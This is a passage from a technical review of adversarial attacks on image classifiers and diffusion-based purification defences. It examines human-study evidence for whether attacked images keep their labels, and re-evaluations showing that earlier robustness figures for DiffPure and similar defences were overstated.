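The learned constraint fooled every network more often than the baseline did, at almost the same level of human agreement. But Zhang and colleagues reached its 100% on the network under attack by rejection sampling, discarding samples that failed to fool that network and drawing new ones. The baseline, at 30.2%, evidently had no such selection, and this affects the results on the other networks too. If every baseline image that fooled another network also fooled the one under attack, then 58% of the baseline's successful images transferred to the version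 without adversarial training, close to the learned constraint's 61.4%. For the other three networks, the same calculation gives the baseline 36%, 29% and 41%, all at least slightly higher than the learned constraint's rates. These are upper limits, but they mean that selection alone could account for the whole advantage on those three networks and for most of it on the version without adversarial training.

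The human labels are similarly incomplete. All the images from the learned constraint fooled the network, so 92.6% of its successful images kept their digit. Nobody reported the same share for the baseline. It could be anywhere from 65%, if every image that lost its digit fooled the network, to 100%, if none of them did. The experiment is therefore compatible with the learned constraint being much better at preserving digits than the baseline, or slightly worse.

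The similarity model for digits also relies on people to define what counts as similar. Zhang and colleagues chose the shifts, rotations and warps, and they call this choice subjective. Someone has to limit these changes too, because a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9.

Photographs have no list of harmless changes, so the evidence for them is less direct. Zhang and colleagues compared their fine-tuned diffusion model with four colour attacks but no norm-bounded attack. Annotators saw each original next to its altered version and had to say which one a computer had modified. Guessing would have given an error rate of 50%. They chose wrongly 25% to 31% of the time for the diffusion attack and 17% for cAdv, the colour attack that was hardest to spot. A stronger classifier factor raised the diffusion attack's average success rate on networks and defences it hadn't used from 51.6% to 59.6%, but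 made the changes easier to spot. Natural Color Fool transferred best, at 66.2%, but annotators mistook its picture for the original only 2.6% of the time. The error rates measure how hard the changes were to notice, which is different from whether they preserved the meaning. A bus can be obviously recoloured and still be recognisable as a bus, and the annotators never had to say what either picture showed.

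## Whether people still see the original label

An adversarial image keeps its label if people still give it the original class, looks real if it could pass for an ordinary photograph, and is imperceptibly altered if people can't tell that anyone has changed it. Many human studies, like Zhang and colleagues' test with pairs of photographs, measure only one of these properties, and researchers often treat the result as evidence for the others.

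An image can have some of these properties without the others. For example, changing someone's hair colour can produce a realistic picture of the same person, but anyone comparing it with the original will notice the difference.

### What automatic measures capture

FID compares two groups of images by the average m and the covariance matrix C of their features in a trained network:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace( C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½ )

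The FID formula doesn't use labels. Suppose a test set is half cats and half dogs, and an attack turns every cat into a convincing dog and every dog into a convincing cat. The original and attacked sets would have almost the same feature averages and covariances, so FID would be close to zero even though no image would still match its original label.

LPIPS compares one image with another, so it is more suitable than FID for edited photographs. Kollovieh and colleagues use LPIPS for these and FID for images generated from noise. But LPIPS only measures how much an image has changed, so it can't establish whether people still see the original label.

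An attack can also minimise LPIPS directly. When Kollovieh and colleagues added it to ScoreAG's guidance, the average LPIPS distance on CIFAR-10 fell to about a seventh of its previous value, while the classifier's accuracy stayed at 0%. A low LPIPS is therefore weak evidence of quality when the attack minimises it.

CLIP-based scores come closest to testing whether an image still matches its original label. They measure the angle between CLIP's vectors for the image and for a sentence such as "a photo of a canoe". But CLIP makes mistakes, and an attack may fool both CLIP and the target classifier, so a valid adversarial example could get a low score and an invalid one a high score. Hu and colleagues avoided using CLIP to validate InSUR's images partly for this reason.

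*SCOOTER* compared 15 automatic measures, including LPIPS and structural similarity, with people's ratings of how real each altered image looked. For each attack, the table gives the rank correlation between the best measure and people's ratings, where 1 means they put the images in the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Attack | Best of the 15 measures | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
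| Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift | TOPIQ | 0.46 |
| Jianqi Chen and colleagues' DiffAttack | TOPIQ | 0.27 |
| cAdv | PieAPP | 0.17 |
| Natural Color Fool | PSNR | 0.15 |
| ACA | TOPIQ | 0.14 |
| Zhang and colleagues' diffusion attack | TOPIQ | 0.10 |

LPIPS wasn't the best measure for any attack, so its correlations are no higher than those in the table. These measures are therefore poor substitutes for human judgment, even on realism, and the test didn't cover labels.

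*SCOOTER* also computed a version of FID with features from a newer network. Natural Color Fool got the best score, 147, and Zhang and colleagues' attack got the worst, 1,865, although people found Natural Color Fool's images the least real and Zhang and colleagues' the most real. Sample size probably explains part of this reversal, because this kind of distance tends to come out too high with few images, and Natural Color Fool's score came from about 2,700 images while the other came from about 240.

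### What the human studies asked

| Study | What the raters had to decide | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Kollovieh and colleagues | Which CIFAR-10 class an image shows | Label |
| Poursaeed and colleagues, first study | Which scene or object an image shows | Label |
| Poursaeed and colleagues, second study | Whether an image is real or generated | Realism |
| Qiu and colleagues | Which face images look reasonable | Realism |
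| Xue and colleagues (Diff-PGD) | How realistic the images look | Realism |
| *SCOOTER* | Whether an image is real or modified | Realism and alteration |

Song and colleagues' crowd workers also judged labels, as well as picking out generated digits in a separate test.

Kollovieh and colleagues recruited 60 people to label 200 CIFAR-10 images, with "Other / I don't know" as an extra option. The raters saw the adversarial images before the ordinary ones, so that the ordinary ones couldn't influence their answers. The most common answer for each image became its human label.

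| 50 images of each kind | Classifier correct | People give the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 98% | 100% |
| Photographs edited by ScoreAG | 2% | 94% |
| Generated without an attack | 94% | 94% |
| Generated by ScoreAG to fool the classifier | 0% | 70% |

The edited photographs were on average 0.68 from their originals in the l2 norm, 36% beyond the usual limit of 0.5, yet people still gave all but three of them the original label. People chose the intended label much less often for the fully synthetic images, because the sampler had only a class label to guide it and no photograph to stay close to. Selecting the synthetic images that fooled the classifier also lowered agreement.

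With 60 raters, each image's human label is reliable, but there are only 50 images of each kind. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 84% to 98% for the edited photographs and 56% to 81% for the synthetic ones, so we can be fairly confident that the two rates differ, but not of their exact values. CIFAR-10 also has only ten familiar classes.

Poursaeed and colleagues tested far more images, 2,400 for each version of their StyleGAN attack, and had three workers label each one. The majority label matched the intended one for 99.7% of the noise-based images and 98.7% of the style-based ones. The 12 classes, which included kinds of scene, cars and cats, were easy to tell apart, so these rates may not hold for harder classes.

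In their second study, workers judged 74.3% of the noise-based images and 70.8% of the style-based ones to be real, compared with 74.7% of StyleGAN images without an attack. Almost all the style-based images kept their label, but workers thought nearly three in ten were generated. Most of that loss came from StyleGAN, since the attack lowered the share judged real by only about four percentage points. The researchers also showed workers real photographs but don't report how many passed as real, so it's unclear how far StyleGAN's images fall short of real photographs.

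Qiu and colleagues collected 2,620 judgements from 77 people on face images made to pass the strictest verification threshold. People judged *SemanticAdv*'s images reasonable-looking in 39.1% of trials, compared with 30.3% for a standard pixel attack. The researchers give 50% as the level for random guessing. These results support their claim that the edited faces look better than the pixel attack's. But the label in face verification is the person's identity, and the main text doesn't mention asking raters whose face they saw.

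Xue and colleagues' finding that viewers thought Diff-PGD's images more realistic than PGD's has the same limitation.

### Can people tell that an image was altered?

*SCOOTER* is the largest of these studies, with 346 participants. Its definition of an unrestricted adversarial example has three separate conditions:

1. People most often give the altered image the same class as the original.
2. The classifier gives it a different class.
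3. People's average rating of how real the altered images look stays within a tolerance of their average for unaltered ones.

The experiments tested the last two conditions. Participants never had to name the class.

Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones from a single attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They saw one image at a time, usually without the original for comparison. Before starting, they read examples of filters, odd colours and over-sharp edges, and had to identify the modified image in at least five of six pairs. Six further images served as attention checks.

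The altered images came from 2,966 ImageNet photographs, and each had fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The table covers three attacks that change colour and three that use diffusion models. (The study calls Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift "SemanticAdv", but it isn't the face attack of Qiu and colleagues.)

| Attack | Type | Attack success | Altered images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
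| Zhang and colleagues' attack | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| Colour shift | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

The researchers required evidence that the gap was smaller than 0.2 before calling an attack imperceptible. They chose that tolerance because the average rating of real photographs varied by up to about that much between simulated groups of 50 participants. They used an equivalence test, which assumes the gap is too large unless there is evidence against that, because an ordinary significance test can miss a real difference when the study is small. No attack passed, and the smallest gap was more than five times the tolerance.

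Images altered by diffusion attacks had an average rating of about −1.0, compared with −1.5 for the colour attacks. But the colour shift, the simplest of the six attacks, was rated above four of the other five. ACA does slightly better than the colour shift when attacks are compared by the gap between ratings of real and altered images, because ACA's participants were also less sure about the real photographs.

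The colour shift's good average may be partly due to its low success rate. Participants saw only images that had fooled the classifier, so the average leaves out the 86% of photographs on which the attack failed, some of which might have needed much stranger colours. Natural Color Fool succeeded on 92%, so its average includes many more of the difficult photographs. A fairer comparison would use only photographs on which every attack had succeeded.

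A seventh experiment, which tested an attack designed to transfer between networks, fits this explanation. The attack fooled the ResNet on only 3.6% of photographs. Its images were rated −0.52, about the same as those from Zhang and colleagues' attack, and it also failed the equivalence test. The three attacks with the most real-looking images were therefore the three that succeeded least often. Across all seven attacks, the rank correlation between success and imperceptibility is about −0.9, meaning that more successful attacks tended to produce less convincing images, although the researchers conclude that the two aren't correlated. Seven attacks are too few to establish a general rule.

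These results are strong evidence that none of these attacks should be called imperceptible without qualification. They don't measure how many people would notice the changes in ordinary life, because the participants knew that many images were altered and had practised spotting the signs. The results also depend on the classifier, since an adversarially trained network resists small changes and may require an attack to distort the picture more than an ordinary classifier would.

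The researchers found almost no relation between how real an image looked to people and how many of four other networks it fooled. They take this as a sign that their findings don't depend on the ResNet. But all the images came from attacks on that network, so the check can't show how real the images would look if the same attacks had only needed to fool an ordinary network.

Asking people how real an image looks can't replace asking them to label it. The researchers behind ACA describe its outputs as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn abstractly. People still rated them as more real than cAdv's images, which mostly add patches of colour to an otherwise unchanged photograph. ACA could therefore produce more realistic images than cAdv but preserve the original label less often.

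ACA's transfer results make it more plausible that some of its images have lost their original label. About 53% of the rated ACA images fooled all four other networks, compared with 17% for DiffAttack and at most about 5% for the other methods. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 98.9% of the original photographs correctly but only 26.6% of ACA's images. Asking people to name the object in each image would show how much of the transfer comes from images that have lost their label.

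### GPT-4o as a judge

A study of one attack with *SCOOTER*'s method costs about £215, so the paper tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can process images, could do the rating for a few dollars. The model received similar instructions and the same five-point scale, with one image per request.

| Images | GPT-4o's average rating | People's average rating | Share on the correct side of the scale (GPT-4o) |
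|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.81 | 0.87 | 95.8% |
| Colour shift | −0.91 | −1.06 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | −1.41 | −1.67 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.50 | −1.69 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | −1.51 | −1.39 | 88.7% |
| ACA | −0.63 | −1.16 | 61.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues' attack | 0.50 | −0.52 | 29.5% |

GPT-4o's ratings were reasonably close to people's on four of the six attacks. On Zhang and colleagues' attack, the least noticeable of the six, GPT-4o rated the altered images as probably real on average, while people leaned towards rating them as modified. GPT-4o can therefore be used to identify obvious attacks cheaply, but a high rating from it is poor evidence that an attack would fool people. These averages also don't show whether its ratings matched people's on individual images.

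GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models need to be compared with people separately. It was also used only to judge whether an image looked modified. Asking a model to name the object would be more relevant to the label, but the model could make the same mistakes as the target classifier, as CLIP can.

### Correcting the success rate

The valid success rate counts only the images that fool the classifier and also keep their label:

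share of images that fool the classifier × share of those that keep their label

If an attack fools the classifier on 95% of images and people still see the original label in 80% of those, the valid success rate is 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%. Out of 1,000 attempts, 950 fool the classifier, but people no longer see the original label in 190 of these, which leaves 760 valid adversarial examples.

The correction can change which attack is better. An attack that fools the classifier 85% of the time and keeps the original label on 95% of those images has a valid success rate of about 81%. That is higher than the first attack's valid success rate, even though the first attack fools the classifier more often.

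The 80% has to be measured on images that fooled the classifier. If people had instead labelled a sample of all the attempts, the valid success rate could be between 75% and 80%, depending on how many of the failed attempts kept their label. A small human study adds more uncertainty. If 40 of 50 images kept their label, the 95% confidence interval for the 80% would be about 67% to 89%, and the valid success rate would be between roughly 64% and 84%.

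Of ScoreAG's 50 edited photographs, 49 fooled the classifier and 47 kept their label. Either 46 or 47 did both, so the valid success rate was 92% or 94%. For the synthetic images, the 70% is only the second factor in the formula, the share of images that fooled the classifier and also kept their label. Kollovieh and colleagues had already discarded every image that failed to fool the classifier, so the study doesn't give a success rate per generated image.

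*SCOOTER* didn't ask its participants for labels, so the correction isn't possible for its attacks. Multiplying an attack's success rate by the share of images rated real would give a different quantity, because people can still see the original label in an obviously altered image.

### Coarse labels for fine classes

Asking people for the label works only if they know the classes. ImageNet has many classes that most people can't tell apart, and Kollovieh and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 for their study partly for that reason. If a rater can't tell a tiger shark from a great white, a wrong answer might mean that the picture is damaged or just that the rater doesn't know sharks well.

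One remedy is to merge such classes into a coarser one. When Poursaeed and colleagues tested pictures of cars and cats on an ImageNet classifier, they accepted any of the relevant ImageNet classes as correct. In their stricter test of InSUR, Hu and colleagues required the wrong answer to fall outside the original label's broader category.

If people judge only the coarse label, the classifier has to be scored on that label too. Suppose an attack edits 100 photographs of tiger sharks, and the classifier then labels 40 as other sharks, 30 as something that isn't a shark, and 30 correctly. People say that all 100 show a shark. Counting every change of class as a success would give 70%, but people haven't confirmed that the 40 still show tiger sharks. The attack may have changed the species, so the classifier could be right. With "shark" as the label for both, the valid success rate is 30%.

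A coarse test makes the result easier to trust but ignores real mistakes within the broader class. In ScoreAG's shark example, the classifier's change from tiger shark to hammerhead would no longer count, even though the animal was still plainly a tiger shark. The test therefore tends to give a lower success rate, and it can't measure how well a classifier makes fine distinctions.

Coarse labels also don't help when a picture contains several objects. A photograph of skis in front of a mountain has two correct ImageNet labels, so an attack that switches the classifier's answer from one to the other hasn't caused a mistake. *SCOOTER* removed such photographs, along with any that showed no ImageNet object, which reduced the 50,000 candidates to 39,394 before any other selection.

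Some tasks need specific labels. For a classifier of bird species, the label "bird" is too broad to show whether one species has been mistaken for another. For face recognition, raters would have to compare the altered image with reference photographs and judge whether it still shows the same person, since the label "face" applies to everyone.

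## Diffusion purification of small perturbations

GANs and diffusion models can make adversarial images, and they can also purify images before a classifier receives them. Researchers have mostly tested this defence on norm-bounded perturbations.

### Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN, which Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa published in 2018, uses a GAN trained only on clean images. For each incoming image x, it searches by gradient descent for the latent code z that minimises

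‖G(z) − x‖²

and gives the classifier G(z) in place of x. If the generator can only draw natural images, no code reproduces a faint adversarial pattern, so the pattern disappears. The defender doesn't have to retrain the classifier or know which attack to expect.

Running PGD on the classifier alone is a poor test of such a defence, because the purifier changes the image afterwards. A fair test needs an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. But the attacker then has to differentiate through the whole search for z, which is difficult. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner avoided this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient as if it were a simpler function, usually one that returns its input unchanged. This approximation is reasonable if the purified image closely resembles the input.

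Their attack got past Defense-GAN on a little under half of MNIST digits. They also found latent codes whose images the classifier misclassified, so even a perfect search for z wouldn't have made the defence secure. Song and colleagues' GAN attack, from the same year, searches for such codes.

### DiffPure and its three premises

Weili Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure in 2022. It replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, and the search with a fixed procedure:

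1. Add noise to the incoming image up to a chosen level t, as in diffusion training.
2. Run the sampler from level t back to zero.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The first two steps are those of SDEdit, applied to a photograph that may have been attacked instead of a sketch. The argument for the defence has three premises: adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, denoising returns a natural image, and that image still has the original label.

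Nie and colleagues support the first premise with a theorem. Let pₜ be the distribution of clean images after noising to level t, and qₜ the distribution of attacked images after the same noising. The KL divergence between them measures how easily one can tell samples of the two apart, and is zero if the distributions are identical. The theorem states that

d/dt KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ) ≤ 0

so more noise never makes the two easier to tell apart. If noise enters at a rate g(t)², the derivative equals

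−½ g(t)² · E ‖∇ log pₜ(x) − ∇ log qₜ(x)‖²

where the average E runs over x drawn from pₜ. This is a squared quantity with a minus sign in front, so it can't be positive.

The theorem gives the direction of change but not how much noise is enough. It also compares whole populations of images, so it doesn't show whether any one image returns to its own class. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *NADD* and illustrate it with data clustered around +1 and −1. Suppose each cluster is a class and noising leaves 80% of the signal's variance. A point at +1 becomes 0.89 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.45. It falls below zero about 2% of the time, and deterministic denoising then moves it to the wrong cluster. If only 8% of the variance is left, this happens 38% of the time.

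The first and third premises are therefore hard to satisfy together. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) tested noise levels on CIFAR-10 from 30 to 300 steps of a 1,000-step schedule, and accuracy on clean images fell steadily as the noise increased. Kang, Song and Li (2023) found in their *DiffAttack* tests that a moderate amount worked best, because less noise made the defence easier to attack and more noise damaged clean images.

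The second premise depends on what the diffusion model has learned. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with purifiers trained on different image datasets. Under an l∞ attack with the usual limit of 8/255, robust accuracy was 35.5% with a purifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 37.9% with one trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It was only 7.7% with a purifier trained on photographs of food.

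### How much of the perturbation survives the noise

Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values scaled from −1 to 1, and an attacker adds 8/255 of that range, or 0.063, to every value. If aₜ is 0.8, which is slightly less noise than 150 steps of Ho and colleagues' schedule would add, the noising formula shrinks the perturbation to 0.063 × √0.8 ≈ 0.056 and adds noise with a standard deviation of √0.2 ≈ 0.447. At any single value, the noise is about eight times as large as the perturbation.

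The perturbation is much larger relative to the noise when one adds up all 3,072 values. It contributes 3,072 × 0.056 ≈ 172 to the sum. The noise is independent from value to value and mostly cancels, so its sum has a standard deviation of only √3,072 × 0.447 ≈ 25. Along its own direction, the perturbation is therefore about 7 times the noise's standard deviation. The KL divergence between the noised clean image and the noised attacked image is half the square of that ratio, or about 24 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A perturbation with mixed signs gives the same result, because one can flip the sign of each value where the perturbation is negative before adding.

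The next table repeats the calculation for other amounts of noise. The last column shows how often someone who knew the original image and the perturbation would misjudge whether a noised image contained the perturbation.

| Signal variance left | Standard deviations | KL divergence (nats) | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (step 100) | 10.4 | 54 | 1 in 11 million |
| 0.80 | 7.0 | 24 | 1 in 4,000 |
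| 0.52 (step 250) | 3.6 | 6.6 | 1 in 28 |
| 0.08 (step 500) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3 in 10 |

The divergence falls from row to row, as it must under the theorem. But it is still large at the 100 to 150 steps of noise that evaluators usually use with DiffPure. Adding enough noise to hide the perturbation also destroys most of the picture.

Kang and colleagues derive an upper bound on a related quantity, the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For this example, the part of their bound that covers the noising is 1.41. The distance can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any value. The actual distance is about 0.9995.

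The calculation shows that the noise alone does not remove the attack, but it does not prove that purification must fail. It compares one image with its own altered copy, while the theorem compares populations of images, which can overlap much more because, for instance, a slightly brighter photograph is still an ordinary photograph. The denoiser also has no access to the original or the perturbation, and it may well replace an unnatural pattern with natural detail. The protection has to come from the denoiser, and an attacker who can work out how the denoiser responds can look for patterns that it preserves, as Diff-PGD does.

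The calculation also suggests that purifiers should do better against perturbations within the usual l2 limit of 0.5. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an l2 length of 1.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three and a half times that limit. At aₜ = 0.8, a perturbation of length 0.5 shifts the noisy image by only 2 standard deviations of the added noise.

### Why the first robustness figures were too high

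In its original evaluation, DiffPure reached 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (l∞, 8/255) with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. In a comparison from *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), adversarially trained networks of the same size reach about 65% to 66%. Purification therefore seemed to beat adversarial training without retraining the classifier.

The attack behind that figure used approximate gradients. DiffPure runs the denoising network about a hundred times in a row, so computing exact gradients takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, without storing the steps in between. The method is exact in theory, but Lee and Kim point out that in practice it depends on a numerical solver, whose errors can make the gradient inaccurate. BPDA avoids computing gradients through the purifier by treating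 it as if it did nothing. With either method, an attack may fail because its gradient is wrong, and the evaluator then counts the image as robust.

A purifier also draws fresh noise each time it runs, so a gradient computed for one draw may be misleading for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over several purifications of the same image, usually 20. AutoAttack, the suite of four attacks used to evaluate DiffPure, is a standard test for adversarially trained networks, which are deterministic.

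Randomness also affects the measured robust accuracy. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times and purified each attacked image once, and robust accuracy was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%. When they purified each image 50 times and averaged the predictions, the three accuracies ranged from 55.0% to 58.3%.

Counting an attack as successful at the first mistake can also make it look too strong. Suppose a purified image gets the right label 98% of the time, and the evaluator checks it after each of 100 attack steps. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, even if the perturbation has no effect. Du and colleagues therefore save the finished adversarial image and test it separately with new noise.

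### Lee and Kim's direct gradients

Lee and Kim computed the gradient by ordinary backpropagation through a shorter "surrogate" process, which is possible because a sampler can skip steps, as DDIM does. The gradient is approximate, but the surrogate does nearly the same thing as the full process. They then tested the resulting adversarial images on the full defence. They used 512 CIFAR-10 images, 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT samples, with an l∞ limit of 8/255.

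| Defence | Earlier kind of attack | Robust accuracy | With direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP (diffusion with guidance) | BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP (score-based, close to diffusion) | BPDA | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO (not a diffusion model) | BPDA | 47.2% | 0.0% |

GDMP's performance fell the most among the three diffusion-type purifiers. Nguyen and colleagues plausibly attribute this to its guidance, which steers the denoising towards the incoming image to preserve its content. If that image is adversarial, the guidance also restores some of the perturbation.

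The choice of attack also affected measured robustness. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack but 46.8% under PGD with EOT. The gap was much smaller for the l2 limit of 0.5, where the accuracies were 81.7% and 79.5%. Lee and Kim therefore recommend testing diffusion purifiers using PGD with EOT, with gradients taken through the full defence if memory allows and through the surrogate otherwise.

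They also tested SODEF, a defence that doesn't use a diffusion model and whose evaluation had relied on the adjoint method. With direct gradients, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.3%, slightly below the 53.7% of the same network without SODEF.

### Kang and colleagues' DiffAttack

Kang and colleagues designed DiffAttack (not the editing attack of the same name) to target the purifier. They identify three obstacles: the memory needed for a long diffusion chain, the purifier's randomness, and gradients that shrink or blow up as they pass through thousands of network layers.

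Against the last of these, they add a loss at intermediate noise levels. With xₜ for the image on its way up to noise level t and xₜ′ for the image on its way back down, the attacker also tries to increase

average over t of [ weight(t) · distance(xₜ, xₜ′) ]

A large distance means that denoising isn't retracing the noising path, so the purified image is likely to be a poor reconstruction. Because the loss applies at many points along the chain, its gradient doesn't always have to pass through the whole chain. Applying the loss evenly across the noise levels worked better than applying it only at the beginning or end. To save memory, the attack uses a form of gradient checkpointing, as APA does.

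Kang and colleagues report that this lowered robust accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (l∞, 8/255) and more than 10 on ImageNet (l∞, 4/255), compared with earlier attacks. They measured a robust accuracy of 46.9% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, almost the same as Lee and Kim's result.

That agreement was partly accidental. When Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack and tested each finished image with 50 new purifications, DiffPure kept 61.6% accuracy. They warn that counting an attack as successful at the first random mistake overstates its strength, and this may explain much of the difference.

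### Exact gradients in 2026

Du and colleagues' MEFA also uses checkpointing and computes the exact gradient through the whole purifier. It saves the noise drawn at each step so that the recomputed steps match the original ones. The running time roughly doubles.

Their tests change only the attack and keep the defence the same, which makes the comparison unusually clean. The next table's figures are all for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, with an l∞ limit of 8/255 and 50 purifications per finished image.

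| How the attacker computes the gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 91.7% |
| BPDA | 86.1% |
| DiffAttack | 61.6% |
| Lee and Kim's surrogate | 50.6% |
| Exact gradient | 41.8% |

Accuracy was about 93% without any attack, so the adjoint method barely reduced it. That row uses 100 images, while the others use 510, and the surrogate run started from a lower clean accuracy of 87%. The exact attack took 18 minutes per image, the adjoint method 23 and the surrogate 4. Lee and Kim's surrogate method therefore remains useful as a quick check, although it missed about nine percentage points of vulnerability.

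Du and colleagues also revised the figures for other purifiers and settings.

| Defence | Dataset, norm and limit | Earlier figure | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, l∞, 8/255 | 70.6% | 41.8% |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 79.5% (Lee and Kim) | 77.7% |
| Purifier with the discrete sampler of Ho and colleagues | CIFAR-10, l∞, 8/255 | 54.7% (Kang and colleagues) | 35.5% |
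| DiffPure with ResNet-50 | ImageNet, l∞, 4/255 | 40.9% | 22% |
| DiffPure with WideResNet-50-2 | ImageNet, l∞, 4/255 | 44.4% | 34% |
| Purifier with an energy-based model | CIFAR-10, l∞, 8/255 | 54.9% | 6.1% |

The last purifier uses a different kind of generative model and takes 1,500 small noisy steps. Its earlier figure came from BPDA, and shows how badly that approximation can mislead over a long chain of steps.

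The CIFAR-10 results are fairly precise. With 510 images, the 95% confidence interval for DiffPure's 41.8% is roughly 38% to 46%. The ImageNet results come from only 100 images, so the 22% could be from 15% to 31%, and the 34% from 26% to 44%. The drop for ResNet-50 is therefore clear, but the drop for WideResNet-50-2 could be much smaller than it looks.

The l2 figure hardly changed, which fits the noise calculation. Averaging 50 purifications per image instead of using one raised robust accuracy under the l2 attack from 70.0% to 77.7%, but lowered it slightly under the l∞ attack, from 43.5% to 41.8%. Averaging reinforces whichever answer most of the purifications give, so it only helps on images where most of them are right. It also takes the defender 50 times as much computation.

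Purification also lowers accuracy on images that haven't been attacked. The classifier got 95.1% of the 510 CIFAR-10 photographs right without a purifier, about 89% after one run of DiffPure and 93.3% with the average of 50 runs. On the ImageNet photographs, one purification lowered accuracy from 90% to 75% with ResNet-50 and to 82% with WideResNet-50-2. DiffPure still protects a classifier that would otherwise get almost nothing right under attack, but on CIFAR-10 with an l∞ limit it now does clearly worse than adversarial training.

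### DiffBreak's low-frequency changes

DiffBreak, an attack by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, limits the perceptual distance LPIPS rather than the change to each colour value. It favours low-frequency changes, which vary slowly across the picture like a soft shadow.

Wesego and Rooshenas ran this attack on CIFAR-10 against two standard purifiers, one that denoises in a single step and a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model. Robust accuracy was 0.0% for both. The test used 64 images and averaged three trials, because each attack took 100 steps with 20 purifications per step. With no correct answers on 64 images, the true accuracy could still be as high as about 5%, which would hardly change the conclusion. The 0.0% isn't comparable with the 41.8% from Du and colleagues, because DiffBreak doesn't have to stay within 8/255.

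According to Wesego and Rooshenas, such changes are hard for denoisers to remove because they resemble natural images. The noise calculation supports this explanation, because random noise hides all perturbations of the same l2 length equally well, whether they are smooth or speckled. Any difference must therefore arise in the denoising. A denoiser can treat fine speckle as noise, but it has to keep soft shading, which is common in real photographs.

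### Purifiers that optimise the image

Wesego and Rooshenas also propose two defences that change the image by optimisation, instead of noising it once and running the sampler. AAOpt (2025) searches for an image that is probable under the diffusion model and whose difference from the input resembles an adversarial perturbation. The second condition requires another model, trained on examples of attacks.

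TARO needs no such model. At each update, it adds a little noise to the current image and denoises it, adds more noise to another copy and denoises that too, and then moves the image towards

target = coarse + γ · (fine − coarse)

Here "coarse" is the result from the noisier copy, which has lost more of the perturbation but also more detail, and "fine" is the result from the less noisy copy. With γ = 1, the target is the fine version. The best value against l∞ attacks was 1.5, which exaggerates the difference between the coarse and fine versions. At γ = 3, robust accuracy dropped from 87% to 56%.

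The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with the same WideResNet-28-10. The first two columns of results use an l∞ limit of 8/255.

| Defence | PGD with approximate gradient | AutoAttack with full gradient (128 images) | DiffBreak's low-frequency attack (64 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAOpt | 85.1% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| TARO | 88.3% | 71.1% | – |
| TARO combined with AAOpt | 86.9% | 87.5% | 90.1% |

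TARO's headline figure of 88.3% comes from a PGD attack that approximated the gradient using one step of the optimisation. When TARO's designers ran the attack with the full gradient, the figure fell by 17 percentage points. The two defences that include a model of perturbations remained robust to the full-gradient attack. They also resisted DiffBreak images made against the standard purifier, where AAOpt scored 93.2% and the combination 94.7%.

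These figures are much higher than any re-evaluation has found for DiffPure, but they all come from the defences' designers and need an independent test. The PGD test approximated the gradient and the full-gradient test used AutoAttack, so neither used the combination that Lee and Kim recommend. A defence that models perturbations may also do worse against kinds of perturbation missing from its training examples.

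Wesego and Rooshenas's re-evaluation of CLIPure, an earlier purifier by another group that also optimises the image, gives good reason for caution. CLIPure's two versions were reported to have robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack (l∞, 8/255). They found that the original evaluation had treated the gradient inside the purifier as a constant, so the attacker couldn't tell how the purifier would react to a changed input. After they corrected this, the robust accuracy of both versions fell to 0.0%.

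### Using more noise

Nguyen and colleagues' defence, NADD, aims to add enough noise to overwhelm the perturbation, and uses the incoming image to keep the content from drifting. It guides denoising towards a random point at a set distance from that image, which avoids GDMP's mistake of aiming at the image itself. The point is far enough away to leave out the perturbation and close enough to keep the object. While there is still a lot of noise, each denoising step moves partly towards this point. The pull weakens as the noise falls, and then stops.

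They prove that, with suitable settings, the sample is very likely to be within the outer distance of the incoming image when the pull stops. For the inner distance, they guarantee only a probability of at least 1/(2√(2π) · N) for N denoising steps, which is 0.7% for the 29 steps they use on ImageNet. Neither guarantee concerns the label.

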